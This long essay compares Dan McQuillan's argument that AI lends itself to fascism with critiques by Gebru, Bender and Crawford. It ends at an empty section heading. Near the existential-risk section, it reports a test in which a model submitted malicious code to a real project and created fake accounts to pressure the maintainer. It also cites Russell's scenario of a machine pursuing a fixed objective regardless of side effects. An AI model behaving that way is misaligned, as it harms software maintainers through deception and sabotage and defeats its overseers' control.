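# Dan McQuillan's anti-fascist critique of AI compared with those of Gebru, Bender, Crawford and Benjamin

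## McQuillan's case that AI lends itself to fascism

Dan McQuillan, a lecturer in creative and social computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, argues in *Resisting AI: An Anti-fascist Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that AI lends itself to fascist politics and that people should resist it instead of trying to improve it. Four other writers criticise many of the same things. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote that paper with her and holds that such models join word forms without reference to meaning. Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) describes AI as an industry that takes minerals, energy, labour and data. Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton, studies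 technologies that look neutral but reproduce racial inequality.

Fascism is central to McQuillan's account but not to those of Gebru, Bender, Crawford and Benjamin. He also calls himself an AI abolitionist. Abolition, an idea from the movements against slavery and prisons, means ending an institution and building something else in its place. McQuillan's alternative starts with people's councils and much less large-scale computing. Reform, by contrast, would keep AI systems and change their data, design, ownership or legal limits.

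After a PhD in experimental particle physics, McQuillan worked with people with learning disabilities and mental health problems, built websites with asylum seekers, and held digital jobs at Amnesty International and the National Health Service. His physics training is probably why he starts his critique from the mathematics. His examples mostly involve patients, claimants and migrants, the kinds of people he met in his later jobs.

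### What a model does with a list of people

Most current AI is machine learning, in which a program finds rules in past examples instead of an engineer writing them. In *Predicted benefits, proven harms*, McQuillan (2023) calls optimisation the fundamental mechanism. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, sometimes billions of them. Its makers choose a target, such as the cases that investigators marked as fraud in earlier years, and a loss function, which measures the gap between the model's output and that target. The program then optimises the model by repeatedly adjusting these numbers to shrink the gap. The model can then score new cases, and a cut-off on the score gives a decision boundary, which separates cases the model treats as one kind from those it treats as another.

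In a hypothetical welfare office with 10,000 claimants, 1%, or 100 people, are committing fraud. The office's model catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claimants. It therefore flags 90 fraudulent claimants and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only about 15% of its 585 flags are right. The model still classifies almost 95% of all claimants correctly, but a model that flagged nobody would classify 99% correctly.

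Moving the boundary changes the mix of errors. Suppose a stricter cut-off catches 60 of the 100 frauds and flags 1% of the honest claimants. Then 40 frauds go unnoticed and 99 honest people are under suspicion. Which result is better cannot be settled mathematically, because somebody has to decide how many false accusations a caught fraud is worth and what follows a flag, which might be a phone call or a stop on the rent money. McQuillan objects that statistics about a group do not carry over to individuals in this way, and that officials come to trust the score above the claimant's own account.

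A good defence of the model is that it finds about fifteen times as many frauds per check as random selection would. If the office picked 585 claimants at random, it would expect to find about six frauds and would investigate 579 honest people. If the office also added an appeal and a rule that no payment stops before a person has looked at the file, many reformers would call the system an improvement. McQuillan replies that this comparison takes for granted that the office should be hunting for fraud among the poor. He objects to that purpose, so no error rate, however low, could answer him. In *Deep Learning and Human Disposability* (McQuillan, 2022), an essay adapted from the book, he writes that AI in social use accepts "structural conditions as a given" and then locates the fault in the person.

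### From rationing to disposability

McQuillan begins his political argument with the 2008 financial crash. Afterwards, he says, British public services faced more demand with smaller budgets, and officials needed a way to decide who would go without. Software that ranks people at scale suited them. He cites the UK government's 2017 "Transformation Strategy", which promised a push for automation in the inner workings of government. He argues that this apparent efficiency is rationing, and that the ranking also draws attention away from a political decision to protect the wealthy. The second claim assumes that the cuts were avoidable, which many economists and most finance ministers would dispute. Someone who thinks the cuts were unavoidable can agree that models ration services without accepting that claim.

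The technical step in McQuillan's argument, that models rank people, is the best supported. Airbnb's patent for its "trait analyzer" covers scores for narcissism, Machiavellianism and involvement in sex work, for customers and their associates. NarxCare, which American doctors and pharmacists use, gives patients an overdose risk score based on medical and other records. Vets often prescribe opioids for dogs in the owner's name, and NarxCare has counted those drugs against the owner. McQuillan reports that hospitals and doctors have refused painkillers to people with endometriosis because of such scores. This harm is concrete, but much of it comes from the law, because many US states require doctors to consult databases like this one or face professional sanctions.

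McQuillan also thinks opaque algorithms create partial states of exception, situations in which people lose normal legal protection. Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who later joined the Nazi Party, gave the idea its modern form in the 1920s, when he argued that the sovereign has the power to suspend the law for the public good. In McQuillan's version, a person who crosses a statistical threshold can lose a flight, a booking or a benefit and may never learn why. He writes that such a decision has "the force of the law without being of the law". His model case is the American no-fly list, whose criteria are not explained and cannot be challenged.

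This step in the argument conflates two kinds of opacity. A large network's score comes with no readable reason, which is a technical fact. Airbnb's refusal to confirm why it bans people is a company's choice, and the no-fly list worked in secret without any machine learning. Legislators can require reasons and appeals, and courts can enforce them, though McQuillan expects little from either. Cabello Fernández-Delgado (2024), in an otherwise admiring review of the book, disagrees with him about data law, pointing out that fear of litigation under the European Union's data protection rules had led Meta to hold back Threads in the EU. That example concerns the data companies collect, and a claimant whose payment has been stopped needs a different remedy, but it shows that the loss of due process depends on what legislators and courts allow.

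McQuillan moves from exclusion to necropolitics, the Cameroonian theorist Achille Mbembe's word for power that decides who is kept alive and who is left to die. No single decision has to be lethal. Decisions repeatedly support some people's lives and neglect others, until, as he puts it crudely, AI can decide which humans are disposable. His main evidence is the first wave of Covid-19 in Britain, when guidelines classed patients with autism, mental disorders or learning disabilities as "frail" and so gave them no priority for ventilators. Some local doctors sent blanket do-not-resuscitate notices to disabled people.

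This is grim, but people wrote the guidelines and sent the notices without using an AI model. McQuillan himself reports that the hundreds of AI tools developed for Covid made no real difference. So the episode is evidence of what a health service under pressure will do, but the claim that AI would make such judgements routine remains a forecast. He also points out that regression and correlation, the mathematics behind much of AI, originated with the Victorian eugenicists Francis Galton and Karl Pearson. That is true, but the origin of these methods doesn't determine how they are used. McQuillan's own figure of 120,000 excess deaths linked to austerity, for example, is a statistical estimate.

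The final step in McQuillan's argument is entirely political, so how a neural network works has no bearing on whether it is right. Politicians can present the people on the wrong side of the line as a threat to everyone else, which justifies harsher measures against them. The far right can then offer itself as the solution to a crisis that the sorting has made worse. "All it will take is a sufficiently severe social crisis," McQuillan writes.

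McQuillan argues that AI "lends itself to 'fascization'", as Cabello Fernández-Delgado quotes him, because of the way its techniques, institutions and ideology currently fit together. He does not say that AI is itself fascist. He uses the historian Roger Griffin's short definition of fascism as "palingenetic ultranationalism", an extreme nationalism built on a promise of national rebirth, and a fraud-detection model contains no such ideology. Andrus and tang (2022), in *Resisting AI ft. Dan McQuillan*, explain his argument with his term "resonances". The political theorist Langdon Winner had argued that some technologies need particular social arrangements, as a nuclear plant needs central administration. McQuillan adds that AI also encourages a way of seeing that sorts people into fixed kinds and treats correlation as explanation.

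He sometimes makes a stronger claim. In a later essay he describes the technologies of the far right as "innately anti-worker, anti-democratic, and racially supremacist". "Innately" is much stronger than "lends itself", and the steps above support only the weaker claim that AI lends itself to fascism.

### The Veterans Affairs contracts

McQuillan's later essay, *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover*, takes its test case from Washington in 2025. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk ran for the second Trump administration, used a large language model to sort contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides health care and benefits to former soldiers. The model marked contracts fit for cancellation as "munchable". McQuillan stresses the speed of the work. The tool was ready on its developer's second day, and there were 76,000 contracts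 to review within 30 days. He quotes an instruction to cancel contracts for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and he holds, much as Bender would, that a language model understands nothing.

The main facts match those published in June 2025 by ProPublica, the investigative newsroom that obtained the code. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, started on 17 March and wrote the first version of the code the next day. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The model read only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and it valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000. For one contract, which covered the upkeep of ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to reposition patients, the model returned "not found" in every field but still marked the contract "munchable".

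Other details fit McQuillan's account less well. The DEI instruction hardly mattered, since ProPublica found that the model flagged very few contracts on that ground. Nearly every justification depended on whether a service was "direct patient care", and a third cited work that VA staff could supposedly do themselves. The mistakes also had ordinary causes: an old model, undefined terms, and text cut off after a few pages, when OpenAI already sold models that could take in more than 50 times as much. A better model given the whole contract would have avoided many of them. On McQuillan's view that is little reassurance, because such a model would also have been more effective at carrying out the order to cut contracts. The only corrections for past errors that ProPublica found in the prompt dealt with cases where the model had flagged too little.

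It is much less clear how many cancellations the tool caused. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene sequencer for cancer research, but they could have been cancelled for other reasons. Lavingia said that nobody terminated a contract "without human review", and the VA described several rounds of review by its own staff. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025) had already announced the 585 cancellations on 5 March, twelve days before Lavingia started.

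The VA's inspector general reported on the affair in September 2026, after two senators requested an investigation, citing ProPublica's reporting on the tool. Mordowanec (2026) writes in *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*, a Military.com report, that the department had terminated 435 contracts, worth about $1.1 billion, out of 2,210 contract actions under review. Oliverio (2026) notes in *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* that the department had at first put the value at $120.9 billion. Heckman (2026) adds in *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* that the rushed reviews generally complied with the rules for ending contracts.

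People had made "human review" a weak safeguard before the AI was introduced. *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post summarising the inspector general's findings, reports that on 21 February 2025 officials received 1,049 contract actions to review in under eleven hours. An internal email from before Lavingia's time limited the case for keeping a contract to 255 characters. Many staff could not see who made the final decision. This resembles the unaccountable power McQuillan describes, though it was exercised over contracts rather than people. He partly concedes that technology is not the cause when he writes that the wider transformation "isn't driven by tech itself".

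### The dispute over the word

If hurried officials were already cancelling contracts with little information before anyone wrote a prompt, it is fair to ask what AI contributes. Stürmer and Carrigan raised much the same doubt in their 2023 review of the book for the London School of Economics. They accept that careless use of AI can further marginalize vulnerable groups, and they praise McQuillan's explanations of machine learning. But they find the link between AI and fascism "more tenuous", and say he rarely goes beyond the anti-fascist critique of bureaucracy already made in twentieth-century social theory. McQuillan invites this criticism by calling AI an upgrade to the existing bureaucratic order. They are most interested in his remark that fascism "will claim to solve" the contradictions AI amplifies. That would make the connection external, depending on what a movement does later,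 and they think he leaves it undeveloped.

The objection is largely right about fascism but less convincing about novelty. A claimant can read a clerk's rule, however cruel, and a lawyer can challenge it, whereas a boundary that a program has fitted to thousands of old cases may be impossible to put into words. Ranking by machine is also cheap enough to repeat every week for everybody. Both features are new, at least in degree, but any government that wants to ration could use them, a social democratic one as readily as a fascist one.

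By 2026 the argument had extended well beyond McQuillan. In *AI and the New Fascism*, a German bestseller published in English in November 2026, the Osnabrück philosopher Mühlhoff (2025) looks for fascist tendencies in the alliance between the technology industry and the new right. He uses three marks of fascism rather than a definition: hostility to democracy, readiness for violence, and the use of technology as an instrument of power. He defends this breadth by arguing that a narrow concept would lead people to recognize early forms of fascism too late.

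Kremers (2026) published a rebuttal from the left in Jacobin's German edition, *Warum Rainer Mühlhoffs KI-Faschismus-These nicht überzeugt*. Kremers argues that the warning gets its urgency from the memory of Mussolini and Hitler, and that a concept broad enough to cover every anti-democratic, violent and technology-minded ideology cannot simply assume the same urgency. Kremers also thinks Mühlhoff lumps together cyberlibertarians and neoreactionaries, whose ideas differ seriously, and so fails to explain why the technology elite is moving right. The first charge applies less to McQuillan, who uses Griffin's narrow definition and claims only an affinity. But when McQuillan writes of a "virtual camp" produced by algorithms, he relies on history in the way Kremers criticizes.

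In *Technofascism*, Coeckelbergh (2026) argues that digital technologies, the way companies and states govern them, and their political setting resemble features of fascism. He also draws on the classic literature on authoritarianism and totalitarianism, which covers regimes that were not fascist, so resemblance alone does not distinguish fascism from other forms of authoritarianism or totalitarianism. *Digital Fascism and Digital Capitalism* (2026) makes a more guarded claim, describing an authoritarian digital capitalism that "can turn into digital fascism".

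The version closest to McQuillan's is in Toscano's *Capitalising on Catastrophe* (2026). Toscano uses the word "technofascism" freely but warns against paying too much attention to what right-wing technology billionaires say. He argues that liberal and conservative governments built many, perhaps most, of the far right's legal and logistical tools before its latest rise. His chief example is Palantir, the data-analysis contractor. After the Democrats won the 2026 mid-term elections, its chief executive, Alex Karp, began calling the company's products "essentially progressive". A welfare-fraud model would pass from one minister to the next just as easily, and the new minister could change what happens after it flags a claim without changing the code.

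## Gebru and Bender on language models and longtermism

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) started with a narrower question than McQuillan's when they asked, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, whether a language model can be too big. Google's BERT had 340 million adjustable numbers in 2019, and its Switch-C had about 1.6 trillion by early 2021. Many researchers saw this growth as progress because larger models kept scoring better on tests of language understanding. *Stochastic Parrots* disputes that the scores measured understanding, and argues that the people harmed by this growth were mostly not the people who benefited from it.

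### From form to meaning

The argument about understanding comes from a 2020 paper by Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller. Bender (2023) explained it step by step in a lecture, *ChatGP-why*. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is the relation between a form and something outside language. Bender and Koller treat it as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what the speaker intends by it. Understanding e means recovering i from e and its context. A language model's training text contains expressions but no intentions, so the model has nothing from which to learn the pairing.

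Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages by undersea cable, and a clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns and begins to answer in place of one of them. It handles small talk about sunsets well. Then the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and she has only a stick, and asks what to do. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller used GPT-2, a 2019 model, to generate its reply, which was "You're not going to get away with this!"

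The paper therefore calls a language model a "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by probability. It defines such a model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" word forms "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning, because they can't help imagining a speaker behind fluent text. The paper also cites experiments in which researchers removed accidental cues from test questions and found that models had been using those cues to get the answers.

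The environmental objection in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" concerns who is harmed by the emissions from training language models. The paper cites an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person accounts for about five tonnes a year. It questions whether people in the Maldives, much of which may be under water by 2100, should suffer the effects of training English models when nobody builds comparable ones in Dhivehi, their language. The 284 tonnes came from a computationally intensive method that searches through many model designs. Training BERT once took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. The harm is unfairly distributed on either figure, but the amount of harm differs enormously.

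The objection about data has held up better. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67% of American Reddit users were men. For GPT-3, it trained a filter to keep pages that resembled those. Another large dataset excluded every page containing any of about 400 words, mostly sexual ones, which probably removed many pages by and for gay people along with the pornography. The paper uses the term "documentation debt" for cases where a dataset is both undocumented and too large to document afterwards, and it recommends smaller, curated datasets. Improving the models does not resolve this objection. In another lecture, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, Bender (2024) describes training collections of trillions of words, mostly undocumented.

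Gebru lost her job before the paper appeared. In her account, which Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots* follows, Google fired her after she refused to take her name off it. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that she had resigned. He said that the authors had given internal reviewers a day's notice instead of two weeks, and that the draft ignored newer work on efficient models and on reducing bias. Gebru had set conditions for staying, including the names of everyone Google had consulted, and had offered to agree a leaving date if the company refused. Google treated this as a resignation and ended her employment at once. Both sides agree that she set conditions, but they disagree about whether she resigned or was fired. The published paper discusses efficiency and smaller models, but its authors were still working on it in January 2021, so it cannot show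 whether Dean was right about the draft.

### Hype, class war and trust

By 2025 Bender's target had widened from large models to the term "AI". In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that it is a sales term for ordinary automation, which leads buyers to imagine a mind rather than a program doing a task. In their view, employers seldom use such programs to eliminate jobs and more often use them to make jobs worse, through closer surveillance, faster work and unpaid checking of the machine's output. In her 2024 lecture Bender points out that ChatGPT, the protein-structure program AlphaFold and the image generator DALL-E are different things, and that calling them all "AI" makes it harder to see how any of them works. This is still good advice for a hospital considering a product sold as "AI", but it is less persuasive as a complete critique now that a single model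 can write software, interpret images and prove theorems.

McQuillan (2023) had made much of this case two months after ChatGPT's launch. He called the program a "bullshit generator" because it guesses at words, and a sentence that makes sense is just a guess that has passed the reader's own filter. This is very close to Bender's account. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* uses the term in a philosophical sense, quoting Harry Frankfurt, for whom bullshit "need not be false", since the bullshitter mainly deceives people about what he is up to. Routledge, in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, objects that people need names for particular faults, not a blanket moral judgement. The objection applies to McQuillan, who also uses the word in a social sense, likening the models' output to marketing and middle management. Using one word for both a technical fault and a political complaint makes it easy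 to mistake evidence of the fault for evidence of what the complaint alleges.

McQuillan and Bender also both object to the hidden labour. McQuillan cites the Kenyan workers who earned about $2 an hour for labelling obscene material so that ChatGPT would avoid it, and Bender's 2023 lecture lists exploitative labour among the things the 2021 paper missed. McQuillan adds that ChatGPT is "an iteration of the class war" that began with the industrial revolution. He argues that employers and governments invest in it because a program that is merely good enough lets them replace workers or make their jobs insecure. He mocks commentators who expect it to reduce staff workloads rather than staff numbers.

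He adds that ChatGPT does more harm as it improves, because people trust it more and its errors become harder to spot. Bender agrees, saying in her 2023 lecture that a search chatbot that is right 95% of the time is arguably more dangerous than one that is right 70% of the time.

Some invented numbers show when this would be true. Suppose people put 1,000 questions to each chatbot. The weaker one gives 300 wrong answers, and wary users catch nine in ten, so 30 get through. The better one gives 50 wrong answers, so it does more damage only if users miss more than 30 of them. That could easily happen. But a chatbot that is right 99% of the time gives only ten wrong answers, so fewer than 30 get through even if users catch none. At that accuracy or higher, the claim holds only if people also start asking it more questions or relying on it where a mistake does more harm. McQuillan expects the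 latter, in health, education and welfare. Bender also argues that even a chatbot that was never wrong would be a bad way to find things out, because a single answer keeps people from comparing sources and refining the question.

### What a checked proof refutes

Part of McQuillan's evidence in 2023 that models reason badly was that the model could multiply 24 by 18 but not 23 by 18, presumably because its training text contained more about 24 than about 23. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI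 took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even if the idea was Buckmaster's, the agents turned it into a complete proof.

McQuillan and Bender tend to treat three claims as one: that models cannot reason, that they lack meaning, and that they serve bad ends. The proof refutes the claim that models cannot reason, in any ordinary sense of the word. It also shows that "haphazardly" is the wrong word. Even if the agents made a great many attempts and the checker threw out the failures, the models had to propose the steps, and chance would not have produced a long valid proof in any number of hours. How well models reason without a proof checker, as they would have to when making decisions for a welfare office, is a separate question.

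The claim that models lack meaning still holds, at least as Bender defines meaning. A computer checks a formal proof by its form alone, so a system trained only on form could in principle write one. But so much turns out to be possible without meaning that the claim now tells us less about what models can do. In 2021 Bender and her co-authors could say that models did well on tests by exploiting accidental cues, but a proof checker offers none. The octopus thought experiment is also dated, since any current chatbot gives usable advice about a bear. It, too, assumes that a model is trained only on text, while developers now also use images and the results of running code. Whether that gives a model meaning is an open question, which the 2020 argument no longer settles.

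The proof is irrelevant to the claim that models serve bad ends. As with the Veterans Affairs contracts, a better model may only carry out a bad order more effectively. McQuillan's talk of class war needs evidence about jobs and wages, and he could be right about those even if he is wrong about reasoning. But he also wrote in 2023 that the benefits of AI were "still speculative", which is no longer true of mathematics.

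### TESCREAL and the descent from eugenics

Gebru's other main target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, ask why so many companies want to build one. They attribute this to seven overlapping ideologies, whose initials form the acronym TESCREAL.

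Torres describes the ideologies in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Transhumanism, which Torres calls the "backbone" of the group, aims to re-engineer people into superior "posthumans". Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, around 1990. Singularitarians expect technology to advance beyond human comprehension, perhaps through machines that improve themselves. Cosmists want people to merge with technology and spread through space. Rationalism grew up around LessWrong, a website founded in 2009, and tries to teach people to think more clearly. Effective altruism applies similar reasoning to doing good. Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, came out of effective altruism in the 2010s.

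Torres is alarmed by longtermism largely because of the calculation behind it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that the future could contain 10^58 digital people. If so, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10^40 would save 10^18 lives on average, more than a hundred million times the number of people alive today. Torres fears that anyone who accepts this reasoning could justify almost any harm to people living now.

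In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, Jaiswal (2025) explains the claimed descent from eugenics. A first wave of eugenicists, beginning with Galton, tried to control who had children. A second wave, from the 1990s, has looked to genetic engineering and other technology to alter people within a generation. Julian Huxley connects the two, since he was both an early transhumanist and president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres also find the first wave's attitudes in the present movement, pointing to its preoccupation with IQ and its approving citations of Charles Murray, whom they regard as a racist. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru says she was surprised to find "a direct link": Ben Goertzel, who gave AGI its name, had also written a manifesto for cosmism.

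The history shows that some of AGI's founders held these views, but not that the views drive the industry now. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google also want profits, and Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone building AGI subscribes to the bundle. The history also can't refute a forecast, such as the prediction that a machine might escape human control.

Their objection about testing is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on their genealogy. Engineers test a bridge for a stated load and doctors test a drug for a stated illness, but AGI has no agreed specification. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* collects conflicting definitions from the companies building it, including OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Gebru and Torres call such systems "unscoped". Without a list of a system's uses, nobody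 can design tests to show which uses are safe. Safety researchers concede much of this. *We have no Science of safe AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, accepts that generality makes models hard to test across all possible uses. A laboratory can still test a general model for one particular danger, such as help with bioterrorism, but a pass doesn't show that the model is safe in general.

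McQuillan finds a racial hierarchy in the concept of AGI itself, while Gebru and Torres trace people, institutions and money. He calls AGI "inseparable" from the ranking of intelligence that justified empire, and says longtermists care more about "a future space-faring super race" than about millions of vulnerable people now. IQ testing does have the history he describes, but his version is harder to defend because comparing a machine's results with a mathematician's implies nothing about race.

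McQuillan predicts in *Predicted benefits, proven harms* that Silicon Valley, whose ideologies include longtermism, will converge with the far right. Gebru and Bender don't go that far in their best-known work. Gebru's political charge is eugenics, while *The AI Con*, Bender's main statement of 2025, is about hype and corporate power. In 2025 and 2026, neither appears to have taken up McQuillan's thesis about fascism. The charge of eugenics does not imply that thesis, since Sweden and many American states ran eugenic sterilisation programmes under elected governments.

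### Extinction as a distraction

In a July 2023 interview, four months after an open letter called for a pause in training larger models, McQuillan said that the existential threat from AI is "a bullshit concern" that distracts from the real issues (McQuillan and Megson-Smith, 2023). Gebru and Torres make the related claim that AGI's builders use the language of "safety" to evade accountability, which is repeated in *The TESCREAL Bundle* on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR.

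Some of the scholarship on extinction deserves suspicion. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Several papers treated consciousness or sentience as part of the danger without showing that machines could have either. But the reviewers' search dates from September 2024 and excluded blogs, books and other work without peer review, which they say dominates the debate. Their criticism of those papers is fair, but it is a poor guide to whether the risk is real.

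In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan defends the people under attack. Brennan grants that the acronym is useful, because Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants AI research to stop, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants it to speed up, share assumptions that an outsider could easily miss. But Brennan argues that many people who fear advanced AI are not transhumanists and do not rely on multiplying tiny probabilities by vast numbers. They think the danger is substantial and will arrive within decades, threatening people who are alive now. Brennan concludes that the disagreement is about facts. Whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI could cause extinction in 30 years, not on what they think of longtermism.

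Brennan also says that large effective altruist funders pay for both present and future causes. The CFG report likewise lists discrimination, job losses and environmental damage alongside loss of control. But in the Truthdig discussion, Gebru says that effective altruists had come to dominate AI funding and were in effect preventing her from doing her job. Both accounts can be true, since funders can support work on present harms and still underfund a particular kind of research. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about those risks and no less worried about immediate harms. This counts against McQuillan's charge that the public is being distracted, but it is little evidence about funders or legislators.

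In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that, during a July test with its cyber safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted, and the episode was far less serious than extinction. But such behaviour makes it hard to call the concern a distraction from systems that already exist.

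McQuillan's account of optimisation should make him less dismissive. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025), a critic of longtermism who draws heavily on McQuillan, describes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the danger, in which a machine with no will to power pursues a fixed objective too effectively and takes no account of anything its makers left out. Grba objects that Russell treats human interests as if they never conflicted, and McQuillan would surely ask who chose the objective. But a fraud model that optimises for its objective regardless of the effect on claimants is a small example of the same fault, and McQuillan gives no good reason why the fault should stop mattering in a more capable system.

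## Crawford on extraction and Benjamin on race

Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) starts from what people have to dig up, build and collect before a model can exist, whereas McQuillan, Gebru and Bender mostly start from what a model does. Crawford spent five years on fieldwork, and the book moves from a lithium mine in Nevada to an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, the photographs and labels that train models, and the state agencies that use them. She uses "AI" to mean this whole industry, including its workers, capital and politics, and "machine learning" to mean only the technical methods.

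### From Indonesian tin to Utah electricity

One of the supply chains Crawford traces begins on Bangka and Belitung, two islands that produce 90% of Indonesia's tin. Unofficial miners work from makeshift pontoons. They scrape the seabed with bamboo poles, then dive to suck up the ore through wide tubes. They sell it to middlemen, who mix it with ore from authorised mines and sell the mixture to companies such as PT Timah, the national tin corporation. Timah supplies Samsung directly. It also supplies makers of solder, the metal that joins chips to circuit boards. Those makers supply Sony, LG and Foxconn, which supply Apple, Tesla and Amazon.

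Once the middlemen have mixed the ore, later buyers can hardly tell which part came from the pontoons. Intel, which has more than 16,000 suppliers, needed over four years to gain a basic understanding of its supply chain. Critics have faulted Intel and Apple for auditing smelters instead of mines. Dell blames the complexity of the chain. Crawford thinks the ignorance is convenient because it lets companies deny responsibility for what happens at the mine.

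One objection is that this criticism applies to electronics, or to industry in general, and not just to AI. Solder goes into televisions and washing machines too. AI and Faith's *Review of Kate Crawford’s Atlas of AI*, which is otherwise favourable, finds the environmental harm "not fundamentally different" from that of earlier technologies. Lithium, Crawford's opening example, is an even weaker case because it is better evidence about electric cars than about AI. By her own figures, a smartphone battery contains about three-tenths of an ounce of it and a Tesla Model S about 138 pounds, enough for some 7,000 phones. She also cites an estimate that Tesla used half the world's lithium.

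Crawford acknowledges that AI's extraction continues an older pattern. She compares today's mines with the Victorian trade in gutta-percha, a tree latex that insulated the first undersea telegraph cables. That trade had nearly wiped out the tree by the early 1880s. But if most industries do this kind of damage, most of it would continue after AI ended.

Electricity use is easier to attribute to AI, because AI is driving much of the new demand. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. It projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, slightly more than Japan uses now.

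Crawford tends to choose high figures. In *Minimal Viable Project Architecture*, a 2026 conversation published by Harvard Design Magazine, she cites the International Energy Agency for the claim that AI will use as much energy as Japan within two years. The agency's 2025 projection is for 2030, and it covers the electricity used by all data centres, not the total energy used by AI. *Atlas of AI* also repeats a forecast that data centres' demand would rise about fifteenfold by 2030, which now looks far too high, and it presents the unusually high carbon estimate from *Stochastic Parrots* as the emissions of a single language model.

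The local effects are harder to dismiss. The Stratos Project, a data centre planned for rural Utah, would draw about 9 gigawatts of electricity, twice what the whole state now uses. Crawford says Elon Musk's company xAI brought gas turbines into a historically Black community in South Memphis where many children already have asthma. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides and formaldehyde.

Crawford is also right that companies and governments make energy and water use hard to check. Marina Otero Verzier, an architecture lecturer who speaks with her in Harvard Design Magazine, explains that researchers in Chile found figures for both only because data centres store diesel for backup generators, and storing diesel required an environmental report. The Chilean government then raised the reporting threshold so that data centres no longer had to file one.

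### The warehouse and the photograph

Crawford studies "the rate" in Amazon's warehouses, which is the number of items a worker must pick in a given time. Abdi Muse, who organises East African workers in Minnesota, told her that workers whose rate fell three times would lose their jobs. When workers forced Amazon to negotiate, its representatives were willing to discuss anything except the rate, which they called "our business model". Executives and engineers in Seattle had set the rate and programmed the distribution system to optimise for it, so local managers could not change it.

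Crawford says that factory owners were already timing workers in the 1890s, but that employers' ability to follow workers' smallest movements is new. Afary (2026), in *AI as the Logic of Capitalist Domination*, thinks this attention to time is one of the most important contributions of Crawford's book, because it treats capitalism as a way of organising work as well as dividing up money.

Crawford's main example of classification is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that researchers have used since 2009 to train image recognition. Its creators took the pictures from search engines and the categories from a dictionary database, then paid online workers to sort the pictures into the categories at about fifty a minute. For ten years ImageNet had 2,832 categories of people, including "debtor", "loser" and "kleptomaniac", which was the label on a picture of a woman lying on a beach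 towel. After an art project drew attention to the labels in 2019, the creators removed 1,593 of the categories and about 600,000 images.

Crawford objects that removing the insulting labels still leaves the assumption that a photograph shows what kind of person someone is. ImageNet even had separate categories for assistant and associate professors, although a promotion doesn't change how someone looks. Her objection is convincing for the categories of people, but it hardly applies to those for apples and hot-air balloons. Researchers mostly used ImageNet to recognise objects, so the labels for people are better evidence of what its creators were prepared to assume than of harm to the people in the pictures.

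Crawford then moves from classification to the state. Police who use Palantir's software, for instance, add the people they watch to more databases, which makes officers more likely to watch them again. Jansen and Pooley, in *Neither Artificial nor Intelligent*, highlight her idea of "enchanted determinism", the habit of treating AI as magic that nobody can explain but whose predictions are certain. The welfare officials McQuillan describes show the same habit when they believe the score over the claimant.

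### "Neither artificial nor intelligent"

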